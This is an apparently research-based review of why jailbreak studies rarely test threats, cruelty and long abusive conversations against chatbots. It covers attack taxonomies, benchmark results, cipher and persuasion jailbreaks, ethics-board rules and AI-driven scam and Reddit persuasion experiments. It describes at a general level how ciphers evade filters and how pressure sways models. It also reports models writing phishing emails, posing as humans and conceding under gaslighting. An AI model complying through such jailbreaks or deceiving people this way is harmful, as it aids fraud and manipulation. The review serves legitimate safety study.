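The MLCommons taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues excluded attacks that rely mainly on social engineering (manipulating people instead of breaking technology) and strategies that unfold over several messages. A one-line threat would probably fall under the first exclusion, and a long campaign of humiliation under both.

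The designers may have made these exclusions for practical reasons rather than out of distaste. They wanted every attack to fit exactly one category, and they wanted different laboratories to be able to run the same attack and get comparable results. A program can convert a request into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, identically every time. A threat is much harder to standardise because its effect might depend on its wording and on the model's last reply.

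MLCommons then used the taxonomy in a benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, by sending each one 264 harmful requests, first in plain wording and then disguised by jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark used twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories. MLCommons takes attacks only from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so the benchmark is likely to inherit gaps in those sources.

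Outsiders can't check for such gaps or tell whether any of the twelve attacks includes a threat, because MLCommons publishes the taxonomy and average results by category but withholds the names of the attacks, the prompts and the code. It did the same for version 0.5. Maple and colleagues explain that publication would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test. Both reasons are persuasive, and authorised auditors can see the material.

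Even the category closest to lying, "content framing and deception," has no published result. The team planned to test an attack from it but had to drop the attack after finding a problem with the automated judges that scored the answers.

### Harm categories

Benchmarks also sort requests by harm category, and here the unpleasant subjects are much better covered.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, contains 510 harmful behaviours. Its subject categories include harassment and bullying, misinformation, computer crime and other illegal activities. None of the category names refers to sexual content.

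AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, has twelve hazard categories. Three are sexual: sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content. Others include violent crimes, non-violent crimes, hate, privacy and defamation. Scams presumably count as non-violent crimes, and a message that pressures an adult into sending nude pictures probably counts as a sex-related crime. Bullying has no category of its own. The jailbreak benchmark uses all twelve categories except specialised advice, such as legal or medical questions, where a disclaimer can be enough to make an answer acceptable.

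The jailbreak results for these subjects are not obviously different from the rest:

| Harm category | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% |

These figures are rough. Each category has only 24 requests, and in a comparison with human labels, the automated judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers. But they show that a large public project was willing to test sexual and hateful requests.

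Maple and colleagues point out that newer benchmarks such as SORRY-Bench, SALAD-Bench and JailbreakBench each classify harms differently, which makes their results hard to compare. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only weapons and hacking. A team that relied on a single benchmark could miss bullying or sexual content, depending on which one it picked. This is a weakness of relying on one benchmark, which is different from a whole field avoiding a subject.

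### A coverage ratio

A simple calculation can show whether an attack gets its fair share of study. The coverage ratio is the attack's share of research attention divided by its share of use in the wild:

coverage ratio = share of attention ÷ share of use

A ratio of 1 means that attention is proportional to use. If an attack makes up 10% of research and 20% of use, its ratio is 0.5, so it gets half its proportional share of attention. The ratio doesn't measure how much damage the attack does.

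Of the 507 entries in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 122 (24.1%) belong to "persuasion and deception" and 132 (26.0%) to "obfuscation", which means disguising the text of a request. These figures could serve as the numerator. The denominator is harder to find. The students in Rome could provide one, though they were not attacking models in the wild. The online posts that Gasmi and colleagues collected could provide another, if we match their "psychological" attacks on Discord to persuasion and their technical attacks on GitHub to obfuscation.

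| Attack style | Share of entries | Source for use | Share of use | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | 24.1% | Students in Rome | 18.3% | 1.3 |
| Persuasion and deception | 24.1% | Discord | 52% | 0.46 |
| Obfuscation | 26.0% | Students in Rome | 10.2% | 2.6 |
| Obfuscation | 26.0% | GitHub | 67% | 0.39 |

Each style looks overstudied by one measure and understudied by the other. Discord and GitHub attract different people, so neither provides a fair sample of all attackers.

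The categories don't match well either. The grid has no column for role play, so Iyer and colleagues probably counted much of it as persuasion and deception, while Giarrusso and colleagues put impersonation and fiction in a separate family. If we add that family to persuasion, the students' share of use rises to between 51% and 69%, depending on how many conversations had both labels. The ratio then falls from 1.3 to between 0.35 and 0.47, which makes the style look neglected rather than overstudied.

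For threats alone, nobody has a usable figure for their share of attacks in the wild, but we can work out how large it would have to be for threats to count as underrepresented. Coercion is one of 31 second-level classes in Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy, or 3.2%, so threats would have to make up more than 3.2% of attacks. In the interview study their share is 0 out of 35, so any use at all would be enough. Neither share is a good measure of how much attention threats receive.

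### Why an entry is not a unit of attention

One entry in a taxonomy can stand for hundreds of papers or for none. The most common attack in Iyer and colleagues' collection is GCG, in which a program searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. GCG appears under 29 different names in 376 of the 932 papers, or about 40%, whereas one entry out of 507 is 0.2%. AutoDAN, another automated method, appears in 259 papers.

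Of the 507 entries, 106 have no paper behind them. Iyer and colleagues added these because the wider security literature mentions the attacks or because they seemed possible in principle. The entries also vary in breadth. Sixty each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and one, for altering images, contains 126. A taxonomist could therefore double a style's apparent share just by splitting or merging entries.

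Counting papers would be better, but a paper can mention an attack without testing it. Many papers may cite GCG only as background or run it only as a baseline for something new. The most informative measure would be how many attempts researchers made with each style, on which models, and for how many hours. Nobody has compiled these figures for threats or cruelty.

Iyer and colleagues took their papers from Promptfoo's database, which focuses on security vulnerabilities and has no published criteria for inclusion. They argue that any bias would favour well-studied attacks, so the true gaps would be larger than they report. This may not hold for social pressure, because a psychologist who studies how chatbots respond to insults might not describe the work as security research, and the database could miss it.

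A similar problem affects claims about what benchmarks cover. Iyer and colleagues checked whether HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents had any method in each of the 24 cells. The cell for using persuasion and deception to bypass a model's safety training counts as covered because HarmBench has at least one method there. But that cell has 108 entries, while HarmBench has only 18 attack methods in total, spread over four cells. HarmBench must therefore lack most of the 108, and the missing entries could easily include threats.

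### The case for ciphers

Researchers may be right to concentrate on technical attacks, if those are what capable attackers use. The best evidence for this is *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. They assembled 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers to hide the request, the answer or both. Some replaced letters with runes or emoji, and one encoded the text as chess openings.

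Most of the collection came from experienced red teamers. Fifteen of the jailbreaks were submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and five came from expert red-teaming organisations. At least 14 of these 20 used ciphers. The rest came mainly from academic papers. Zhu and colleagues labelled each jailbreak with one or more of six mechanisms, including encoding, prompt injection and persona manipulation. None of the labels refers to threats or coercion.

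Maple, Tapwal and colleagues warned of the opposite imbalance, in which well-publicised jailbreak styles could dominate tests while less visible methods such as encoding got too little attention. If they are right, a tester with limited time might do better to add prompts that use ciphers than prompts that use threats.

But ciphers don't always work best. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family in the Rome exercise. In the MLCommons benchmark, role play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding was in a group of categories with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may give a harmless answer only because they fail to decode the request.

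The target probably explains much of the difference. Many of the 28 jailbreaks came from people trying to defeat bioweapons protections, which at Anthropic include separate filters that scan the conversation. A cipher can hide a request from such a filter, while a threat might sway the model but leaves the request readable. Experts facing a filter therefore have a practical reason to choose ciphers, however they feel about threatening a machine. Someone trying to get sexual role play or a fake bank call out of a less protected chatbot doesn't face the same obstacle.

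Zhu and colleagues also limited their collection to jailbreaks that they could apply to any question with a fixed template. This excluded attacks such as bullying a chatbot for an hour, however well they worked, because the attacker adapts to each reply.

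## Whether threats and cruelty work on models

Researchers might skip threats and cruelty simply because these attacks don't work. A laboratory with a limited budget has little reason to test a weak attack, however its staff feel about typing it. The best-known evidence for this explanation is an experiment that compared threats with 39 other ways of persuading a model.

### Forty ways to persuade GPT-3.5

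*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields. It labels nine unethical because of their negative consequences for the recipient. The nine are threats, three kinds of deception (false promises, misrepresentation and false information) and five kinds of "social sabotage" (rumours, social punishment, discouragement, exploiting a weakness and making someone dependent). The other 31 include logic, compliments and storytelling.

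Safety-trained models often refused to rewrite harmful requests persuasively, so the team trained a model to do it. They had GPT-4 rewrite one request, about making napalm, three times with each technique, and trained GPT-3.5 on the 120 results. The trained model could then apply the techniques to other requests. The team gave it 42 harmful requests, three from each of 14 risk categories, and had it write 20 versions of each request with each technique, for 840 prompts per technique and 33,600 in total. They sent these prompts to an ordinary copy of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success.

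GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests. Logical appeal and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Threats were generally less effective, so someone who wanted a scam script from this model would probably have done better with a calm argument. Persuasion worked best on requests involving fraud and illegal activity, and less well on those involving hate, harassment and violence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fraud is vaguer and so harder to cover in safety training.

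This result gave researchers a defensible reason to pass over threats from 2024 onwards, but it can't explain why threats were missing from the techniques that Inie and colleagues listed in 2023.

The threats in the experiment may also have been tame, since a model trained on GPT-4's writing composed them. Zeng and colleagues report that 92.9% of the prompts applied the intended technique correctly, but threats made up only 2.5% of the prompts, so most of them could have been unthreatening without changing that figure much.

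In a second experiment, the team tried one technique after another on each of 50 harmful requests until something worked. Within ten rounds of all 40 techniques, they succeeded with at least 92% of the requests on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two early Claude models resisted every request in a three-round version. Because the team stopped at the first success, it's unclear how much threats contributed, but the results show that a weak technique can be part of a strong attack. If a threat worked only 5% of the time and each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

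### What a single message leaves out

Every prompt in the first experiment was a single message, and in the second the team started a new conversation for each technique, so neither experiment tested repeated threats. In sustained abuse, a user can blame the model for refusing, claim to have carried out a punishment and then ask again. Zeng and colleagues ranked techniques by how well they worked in an opening message, and they acknowledge that persuasion typically takes several messages and may mix techniques.

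Real users often become abusive later in a conversation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched 777,000 English conversations from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection for hostility towards the model. Coercive jailbreaks clustered in the first message, but insults and threats built up over a session. Users were also more likely to turn hostile after the model apologised. Much of this hostility presumably came from frustrated people who weren't trying to jailbreak anything. But studies of opening messages, such as Jiang and colleagues' search of chat logs, will miss many of the threats.

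Some later work on persuasion excludes threats by definition. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as influence without coercion. The researchers tested seven principles, including authority, scarcity and reciprocity, on six open models. On one model, Llama 2, the success rate rose from 1.5% for plain requests to 27.7% for persuasive ones. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, since a request counted as a success if any of its seven persuasive versions worked, while the plain version had only one chance. The researchers took their definition from the study of human persuasion, where coercion is a separate subject, and nothing suggests that they found threats distasteful.

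### Whether threats improve answers

Getting better answers from a chatbot is different from breaking its safeguards. People who say that threats "work" often mean that the answers get better. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, remarked that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". A jailbreak, however, has to overcome a refusal, and an exam question contains nothing to refuse. A threat could make a model more likely to answer the exam question correctly and also more likely to refuse a request for a scam script.

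Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested Brin's claim at the Wharton School in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They gave five models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, each in nine versions. One version was the plain question. Others added threats to punch the model, report it to the personnel department, kick a puppy or shut the model down, and two added offers of tips of up to a trillion dollars. The models answered each version 25 times.

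Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful overall effect. The shutdown threat, written as an email, sharply lowered two Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because the models replied to the email instead of answering. The one notable gain, almost ten percentage points on one model, came from a prompt with a story about a mother who needed cancer treatment. The prompt also offered a billion dollars and said the model's predecessor had been killed for careless work, so it is unclear which part helped.

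The averages are reliable, because each one for the science questions is based on 4,950 answers. Fifteen of the 80 comparisons with the plain version were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four. Wording therefore probably had some effect, but it was usually small and didn't consistently favour threats. Meincke and colleagues also found differences of up to 36 points on individual questions, but many of these could be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two identical sets of 25 attempts will differ by at least 28 points about once in 15 comparisons, and the study included thousands of comparisons.

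Rudeness seemed to help in a smaller study, *Mind Your Tone*. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), of Pennsylvania State University, gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It answered 84.8% correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. The rude prompts were fairly mild, and one called the model a "gofer".

The four-point gap amounts to two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times and applied their significance tests to the ten scores for each tone. Repeating the same 50 questions shows that the gap recurred on them, but gives little evidence about other questions. The press covered the result anyway, though Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* included the researchers' caveats about the small sample and the reliance on mostly one model.

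In a follow-up also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran a 50-question test on GPT-4o and found that the gap had almost disappeared. Very rude prompts now scored 82.6% and very polite ones 82.2%. They also tried seven tones on 570 questions from 57 subjects. The new threatening tone combined insults with promises to destroy the model if it answered wrong.

| Model | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
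|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Threats lowered accuracy in three models and raised it slightly in one. All four differences were statistically significant, though for three of the models the tests again compared repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave practically the same answers every time, so Dobariya and Kumar compared its results question by question. Its drop of almost seven points was significant in this test, which is a better guide to how the model would do on new questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which tested other GPT, Gemini and Llama models, also found that models generally did better with neutral or very friendly prompts than with very rude ones.

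Dobariya and Kumar suggest that GPT-5-nano may treat hostile wording as a possible jailbreak and put effort into safety checks instead of the question. They admit this is speculation. If they are right, a threat could make a jailbreak harder. *EmoRSS* (2026) proposes a way to reduce a related problem, in which emotional wording makes models refuse too often.

### The study of 3,390 responses

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reports much larger effects, with improvements of up to 1,336%. The study compared a neutral prompt with five kinds of "threat", using 3,390 responses from versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini to tasks in ten areas, such as policy analysis, translation and programming.

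Few people would call most of these five prompts threats, and none of them insults the model or threatens it with punishment. One mentions serious consequences, another says that senior leaders need the analysis, and a third tells the model that it is an expert whose reputation is at stake. The harshest warns that people will be harmed if the work is inadequate.

The measurements don't show that the answers were better, either. Samancioglu scored features such as length, formality and certainty, but not correctness. The 1,336% figure refers to formal language. In a programming example, the neutral prompt produced a two-line function that sorts a list, which was all the task required. A prompt about mission-critical systems produced a far longer program with extra checks, and the study counted the added length as a 1,302% improvement.

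The statistics are also hard to interpret. Samancioglu divides 176 positive effects by 3,390 responses to get 5.2%, but a significance test compares groups of responses, so a single response can't be significant. Elsewhere, Samancioglu reports positive effects in nearly a fifth of conditions. Negative effects appeared in about a third of conditions, but these included a drop in certainty, which might be an improvement if the original answer was overconfident. The study is reasonable evidence that talk of high stakes changes a model's style, but not that threats break safeguards.

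### Pressure on current models

Newer studies have tested whether pressure can make a model abandon its judgement. These tests resemble jailbreaks more than exam questions do, though a model that gives up a correct answer won't necessarily give up a safety rule.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) pushed eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, towards particular answers. The models adopted the suggested answer 15.0% of the time under plain repetition and 13.2% under emotional wording. When compared on the same model and item, emotional wording lowered the rate by 3.2 points. On questions of personal choice, at least 92% of each model's concessions began at the first push, so persistence added little. The emotions tested included a user's joy and despair, so insults might have a different effect.

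Models differ widely in how easily they give way under pressure. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tested what its title calls gaslighting. Models answered questions about videos, and a user then told them their answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by about 6 points and Qwen3-VL's by about 42. The test involved contradiction more than cruelty, but it suggests that a pressure tactic that fails on one model could work well on another.

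*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) comes closer to testing whether threats can override a rule. One model had to approve or reject something under a written policy, while another model tried to win its approval. In one conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro threatened to file a report that would trigger a formal review of the other model's position. When reviewing models did approve, none of the 71 sentences in their messages that mentioned the threats or their consequences gave them as a reason for approving. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13% of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. A model's stated reasons may leave out what swayed it, so the threats may still have had an effect. The threats also concerned workplace matters, and nothing dangerous was at stake.

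One-line threats look like a fairly weak attack style. They did worse than argument in the only large comparison, and on some models they may be less effective than making no threat. A researcher can reasonably leave them out because other attacks work better, so the omission isn't necessarily a sign of squeamishness.

### Long abusive conversations

Attacks that combine several kinds of manipulation over many messages have high reported success rates. In *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, Liu and Lin (2025) built an attacker that assesses the target model's "personality", then selects a tactic such as intimidation, peer pressure or gaslighting, which here means getting the model to treat its own judgement as unreliable. They report an average success rate of 88.1% across 100 harmful requests and five models.

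This is weaker evidence that abuse works than it seems. The five figures in Liu and Lin's table average 89.9%, not 88.1%, and their figures for Zeng and colleagues' method average 85.7%, not 87.4%. The gap between the two methods is therefore about four points, and most of Zeng's techniques involve no abuse. Liu and Lin's main comparison also combines all their tactics, so it doesn't show how well intimidation or gaslighting works alone. Most of the models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were already old at the time.

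*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let an attacker model choose freely among Zeng's 40 techniques for up to five messages. The attacker never used seven of the nine unethical techniques, but it used the other two, threats and misrepresentation, at least once each. Logic and storytelling were its most widely effective techniques, and its average success rate was 87.3% against four small, older open models.

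Feng and colleagues warn that the unused techniques might still work, because their absence reflects what the attacker learned to use. The training also discouraged slow methods. The reward for a success was divided by the number of messages it took, so a success on the fifth message was rewarded a fifth as much as one on the first. In the final tests, most successes came on the first message. The attacker was therefore very unlikely to learn a form of humiliation that takes an hour to work, even if it works very well.

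Long conversations can weaken safeguards without any abuse. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh step, and it kept falling in longer conversations. It reached 15% for one model, Gemma 4 26B. The replies did not recover when the simulated user's messages became safer, which suggests that the earlier conversation was still affecting them. If a model complies after a tester has abused it for an hour, the length of the conversation might be the reason, rather than the abuse.

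*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how sustained blame and gaslighting gradually pushed an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as chat) towards helplessness and behaviour that resembled self-harm. This shows that an abusive conversation can change what a model does, but a single case can't separate the effect of the abuse from the effect of continued pressure.

To separate them, researchers would need to make the same harmful requests in abusive and polite conversations of equal length. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) shows how to control the wording. Its statements, based on Zeng's techniques, are identical except for one clause, and four people who didn't know the study's design rated how much pressure each one applied. The study tests whether models change their answers, but researchers could use the same approach with harmful requests.

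*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) studies sustained hostility, but only while the model is helping with harmless tasks. It notes that most safety benchmarks instead test whether a model will comply with a harmful request. Neither kind of study tests whether sustained hostility makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Low effectiveness is a poor explanation for this gap, because none of these studies shows that sustained abuse fails against safeguards, and Valen Tagliabue has had some success with it.

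## What research ethics boards do and do not restrict

American ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, normally have no authority over tests of sustained abuse against a chatbot's safeguards, because a chatbot is not a human subject. The boards review research on human subjects before it starts, and they can demand changes or refuse approval. If they did oversee these tests, a board that disliked threats and cruelty could keep university researchers from using either. Ethics boards are therefore an unlikely reason, at least in the United States, that nobody has properly tested this kind of abuse.

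### Who counts as a human subject

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991. It is based on ethical principles developed in the 1970s after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The current version dates from a 2017 revision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

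The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the wording in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

1. The researcher gets information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it.
2. The researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

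Interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject. Intervention includes changing the subject's surroundings for the research. Information is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody will observe, record or publish it. It is identifiable if the researcher knows or could readily find out whose it is.

Under the rule, a board weighing the risks of research should also exclude the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A board that follows the rule would have trouble refusing a jailbreak study on the grounds that criminals might copy the jailbreak.

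### Companies and other countries

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) describe it as binding only institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow it. The rule therefore doesn't normally cover an AI company that pays for its own red teaming, even if the company hires people to do the work. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which probably excludes testing a product just to fix it. Bhalerao, Hamilton and colleagues also point out in *Ethical Practices for Security Research with At-Risk Populations* that many private companies have no ethics board.

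Ethics review is less uniform outside the United States. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, note that it may be left to the researchers or required only with certain kinds of funding. In Britain and the EU, review requirements therefore depend largely on the university and the funder. Data protection law also applies there, whatever an ethics board decides, and gives special protection to information about a person's sex life.

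### What the Menlo Report adds

Computer security research can hurt people who are not its subjects, such as the users of a system whose flaws it reveals. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally et al., 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, addresses this problem. It proposes asking whether research could harm humans, instead of only whether it has human subjects. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (weighing harms against benefits), justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

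The Menlo Report recommends that researchers consider how criminals might use published results, which the Common Rule largely keeps out of a board's review. Under the Menlo principles, a researcher who bullies a chatbot into writing a blackmail letter would have to consider who might copy the method, even though the study has no human subject.

These principles are guidance with no means of enforcement, and the department has since archived the document without replacing it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Only 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name, although 251 discussed something that matched its principles. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers, many of which presented proofs or system designs.

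### Four studies under the Common Rule

Suppose a researcher humiliates a chatbot to see whether it will write a scam script. The chatbot is not a living individual, so neither part of the definition of a human subject applies. The researcher is not a subject either, unless someone is studying the researcher's reactions. Unless the university has a stricter policy, the work can start without ethics review. The experiments with threats by Zeng and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues also sent prompts only to models.

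Whether people paid to red team a chatbot count as human subjects depends on what the researchers analyse. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information *about* crowdworkers from information that only comes *from* them. If the researchers use the transcripts only to find faults in the chatbot, the workers are in effect extra members of the research team. If the researchers also analyse which workers are best at provoking it, or how upset they become, the workers are human subjects.

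Boards differ on which research needs review. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about products might not count as human-subjects research. Loyola University's guidance covers any published research that involves interacting with participants. The same red-teaming exercise could therefore need review at one institution but not the other.

The distinction also creates a loophole. One team can pay people to provoke a chatbot and release the anonymised transcripts, and another can then study the workers' behaviour. Possibly neither project would need review, though a single project doing both would. Papers in this field rarely mentioned review anyway. Only 14 of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at the main language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 reported a board's approval or exemption.

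If researchers email AI-written scam messages to volunteers and record who clicks, the volunteers are clearly human subjects. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults, but not if the researchers deceive people who haven't agreed in advance to be misled. Without that agreement, a board can waive or alter the consent requirement if the risk is minimal, doing so doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would otherwise be impracticable.

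A researcher who analyses users' private sexual chats never contacts anybody, so only the second part of the definition could apply. If the chats come with names or account details, the users are human subjects. If someone has removed everything that would readily identify the users, the rule doesn't cover the study. Research on publicly available collections, such as the one Jiang and colleagues searched for jailbreaks, is exempt even if the collections contain identifiable information.

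Chats are hard to anonymise because people mention their jobs, towns and partners. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. A cautious board might therefore ask for more protection than the company provides by removing usernames. But the researcher would first have to persuade the company to share the chats, and the board has no power over the company's decision.

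The rule thus restricts experiments that send scams to people far more than experiments that threaten models. If ethics boards were the main cause of neglect, we would expect the scam experiments to be scarcer.

### Phishing older volunteers

Boards have nevertheless approved scam experiments, including some on people fraudsters target. In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested whether chatbots would write phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link) and whether older people would fall for them.

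They first sent 40 requests to each of six models. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four types of request. In a separate example, Meta's model wrote a phishing email even though it was told the goal was to scam people. This part of the research involved no human subjects.

For the second part, which a board approved, they recruited 108 volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers consented to take part in "a behavioral study on emails", which was true but didn't tell them to expect fake scams. Each person received one to three AI-written emails, 268 in total. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page that explained the study and asked some questions.

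Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. None of them lost money or gave away a password, though Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised". Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. The trial also included no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the scams more convincing.

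One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers about nearly losing money in a real scam shortly before, when the bank declined the transaction. Some boards might have considered older people too vulnerable for such a study, but this board allowed it, and the study reached people at risk of real scams.

### A week with a false friend

Romance scams are harder to study because the fraudster spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one operation they mapped, 87% of the staff handled the text conversations that come before the request for money. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

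The team then simulated the trust-building stage. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and would involve chatting with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person with six hours' training. The other was a program running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, instructed to deny being an AI. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished, and the researchers say the other ten withdrew for reasons unrelated to harm.

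On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. But the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which could account for some of the gap, and the human partners had far less practice at manipulation than real scammers.

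The board allowed the deception because people already can't always be sure whom they are talking to online, telling the volunteers would have ruined the experiment, no study without deception could answer the question, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards and let people delete their data. The researchers screened out anyone in severe distress, set up keyword alerts, read the chats twice a day, and had rules for stopping a conversation.

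These two experiments refute the claim that ethics boards prevent research on scams. Heiding and Lermen also cite work in which researchers sent simulated phishing emails to employees of three organisations.

A weaker claim, that ethical limits narrow what scam researchers can learn, has much better support. Gressel and colleagues kept the conversations platonic, although they were studying romance scams. They limited the experiment to a week to reduce the risk of emotional attachment, and used an app instead of simulating the theft of money, which they couldn't do ethically. They also wanted to test whether commercial safety filters would catch such scams, but said they weren't ethically allowed to send real victims' conversations to outside companies. They had a model write 250 conversations instead, and none of the filters detected the scam in any of them.

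So we still don't know how well an AI would do at getting money from someone who had been in love with it for three months. The paper doesn't make clear which limits came from the board and which the researchers chose themselves. Either way, the reason for the limits was the risk to volunteers and victims, not distaste for the subject.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Ethics review can also fail to stop a study that causes an outcry. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds, so they used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments over four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts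 had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, so that the first could tailor its argument. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers also lied to the model, instructing it that the users had given informed consent and that it therefore need not worry about ethics or privacy. Some jailbreakers in Jiang and colleagues' chat logs told the same kind of lie.

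A university ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024. The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies, Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee's decisions were "not legally binding", and according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

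The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish its results. The researchers argued that the importance of the subject justified breaking the forum's rules, and a member of the team had read every comment to check for harm. The university assessed the risks as minimal. The outcry is well documented, but nobody has measured how the experiment affected the users.

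The Common Rule is an American regulation, but it would classify these Reddit users as human subjects, because the researchers communicated with them and studied their replies. Its exemption for harmless experiments would not apply, since nobody had agreed to be misled. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers were also deceived, but unlike the Reddit users, they had chosen to talk to strangers for a study and could stop.

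### Refusals, delays and abandoned ideas

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a board refused to let researchers threaten, humiliate or sexually pressure a chatbot. There is more evidence that boards are slow or unsure what to do. Sri Ramulu and colleagues review earlier research, which found that boards often lack expertise in computer security, sometimes decline to review a study because it has no human subjects, and can take a lot of time and money.

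A board that lacks expertise can be too permissive as well as too strict. In one case, researchers tested whether they could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system, without telling its developers. They consulted their board only after conference reviewers advised it, and the board ruled that the study had no human subjects, even though the researchers had deceived the developers. The researchers later withdrew their paper, and some security conferences set up their own ethics committees, partly in response.

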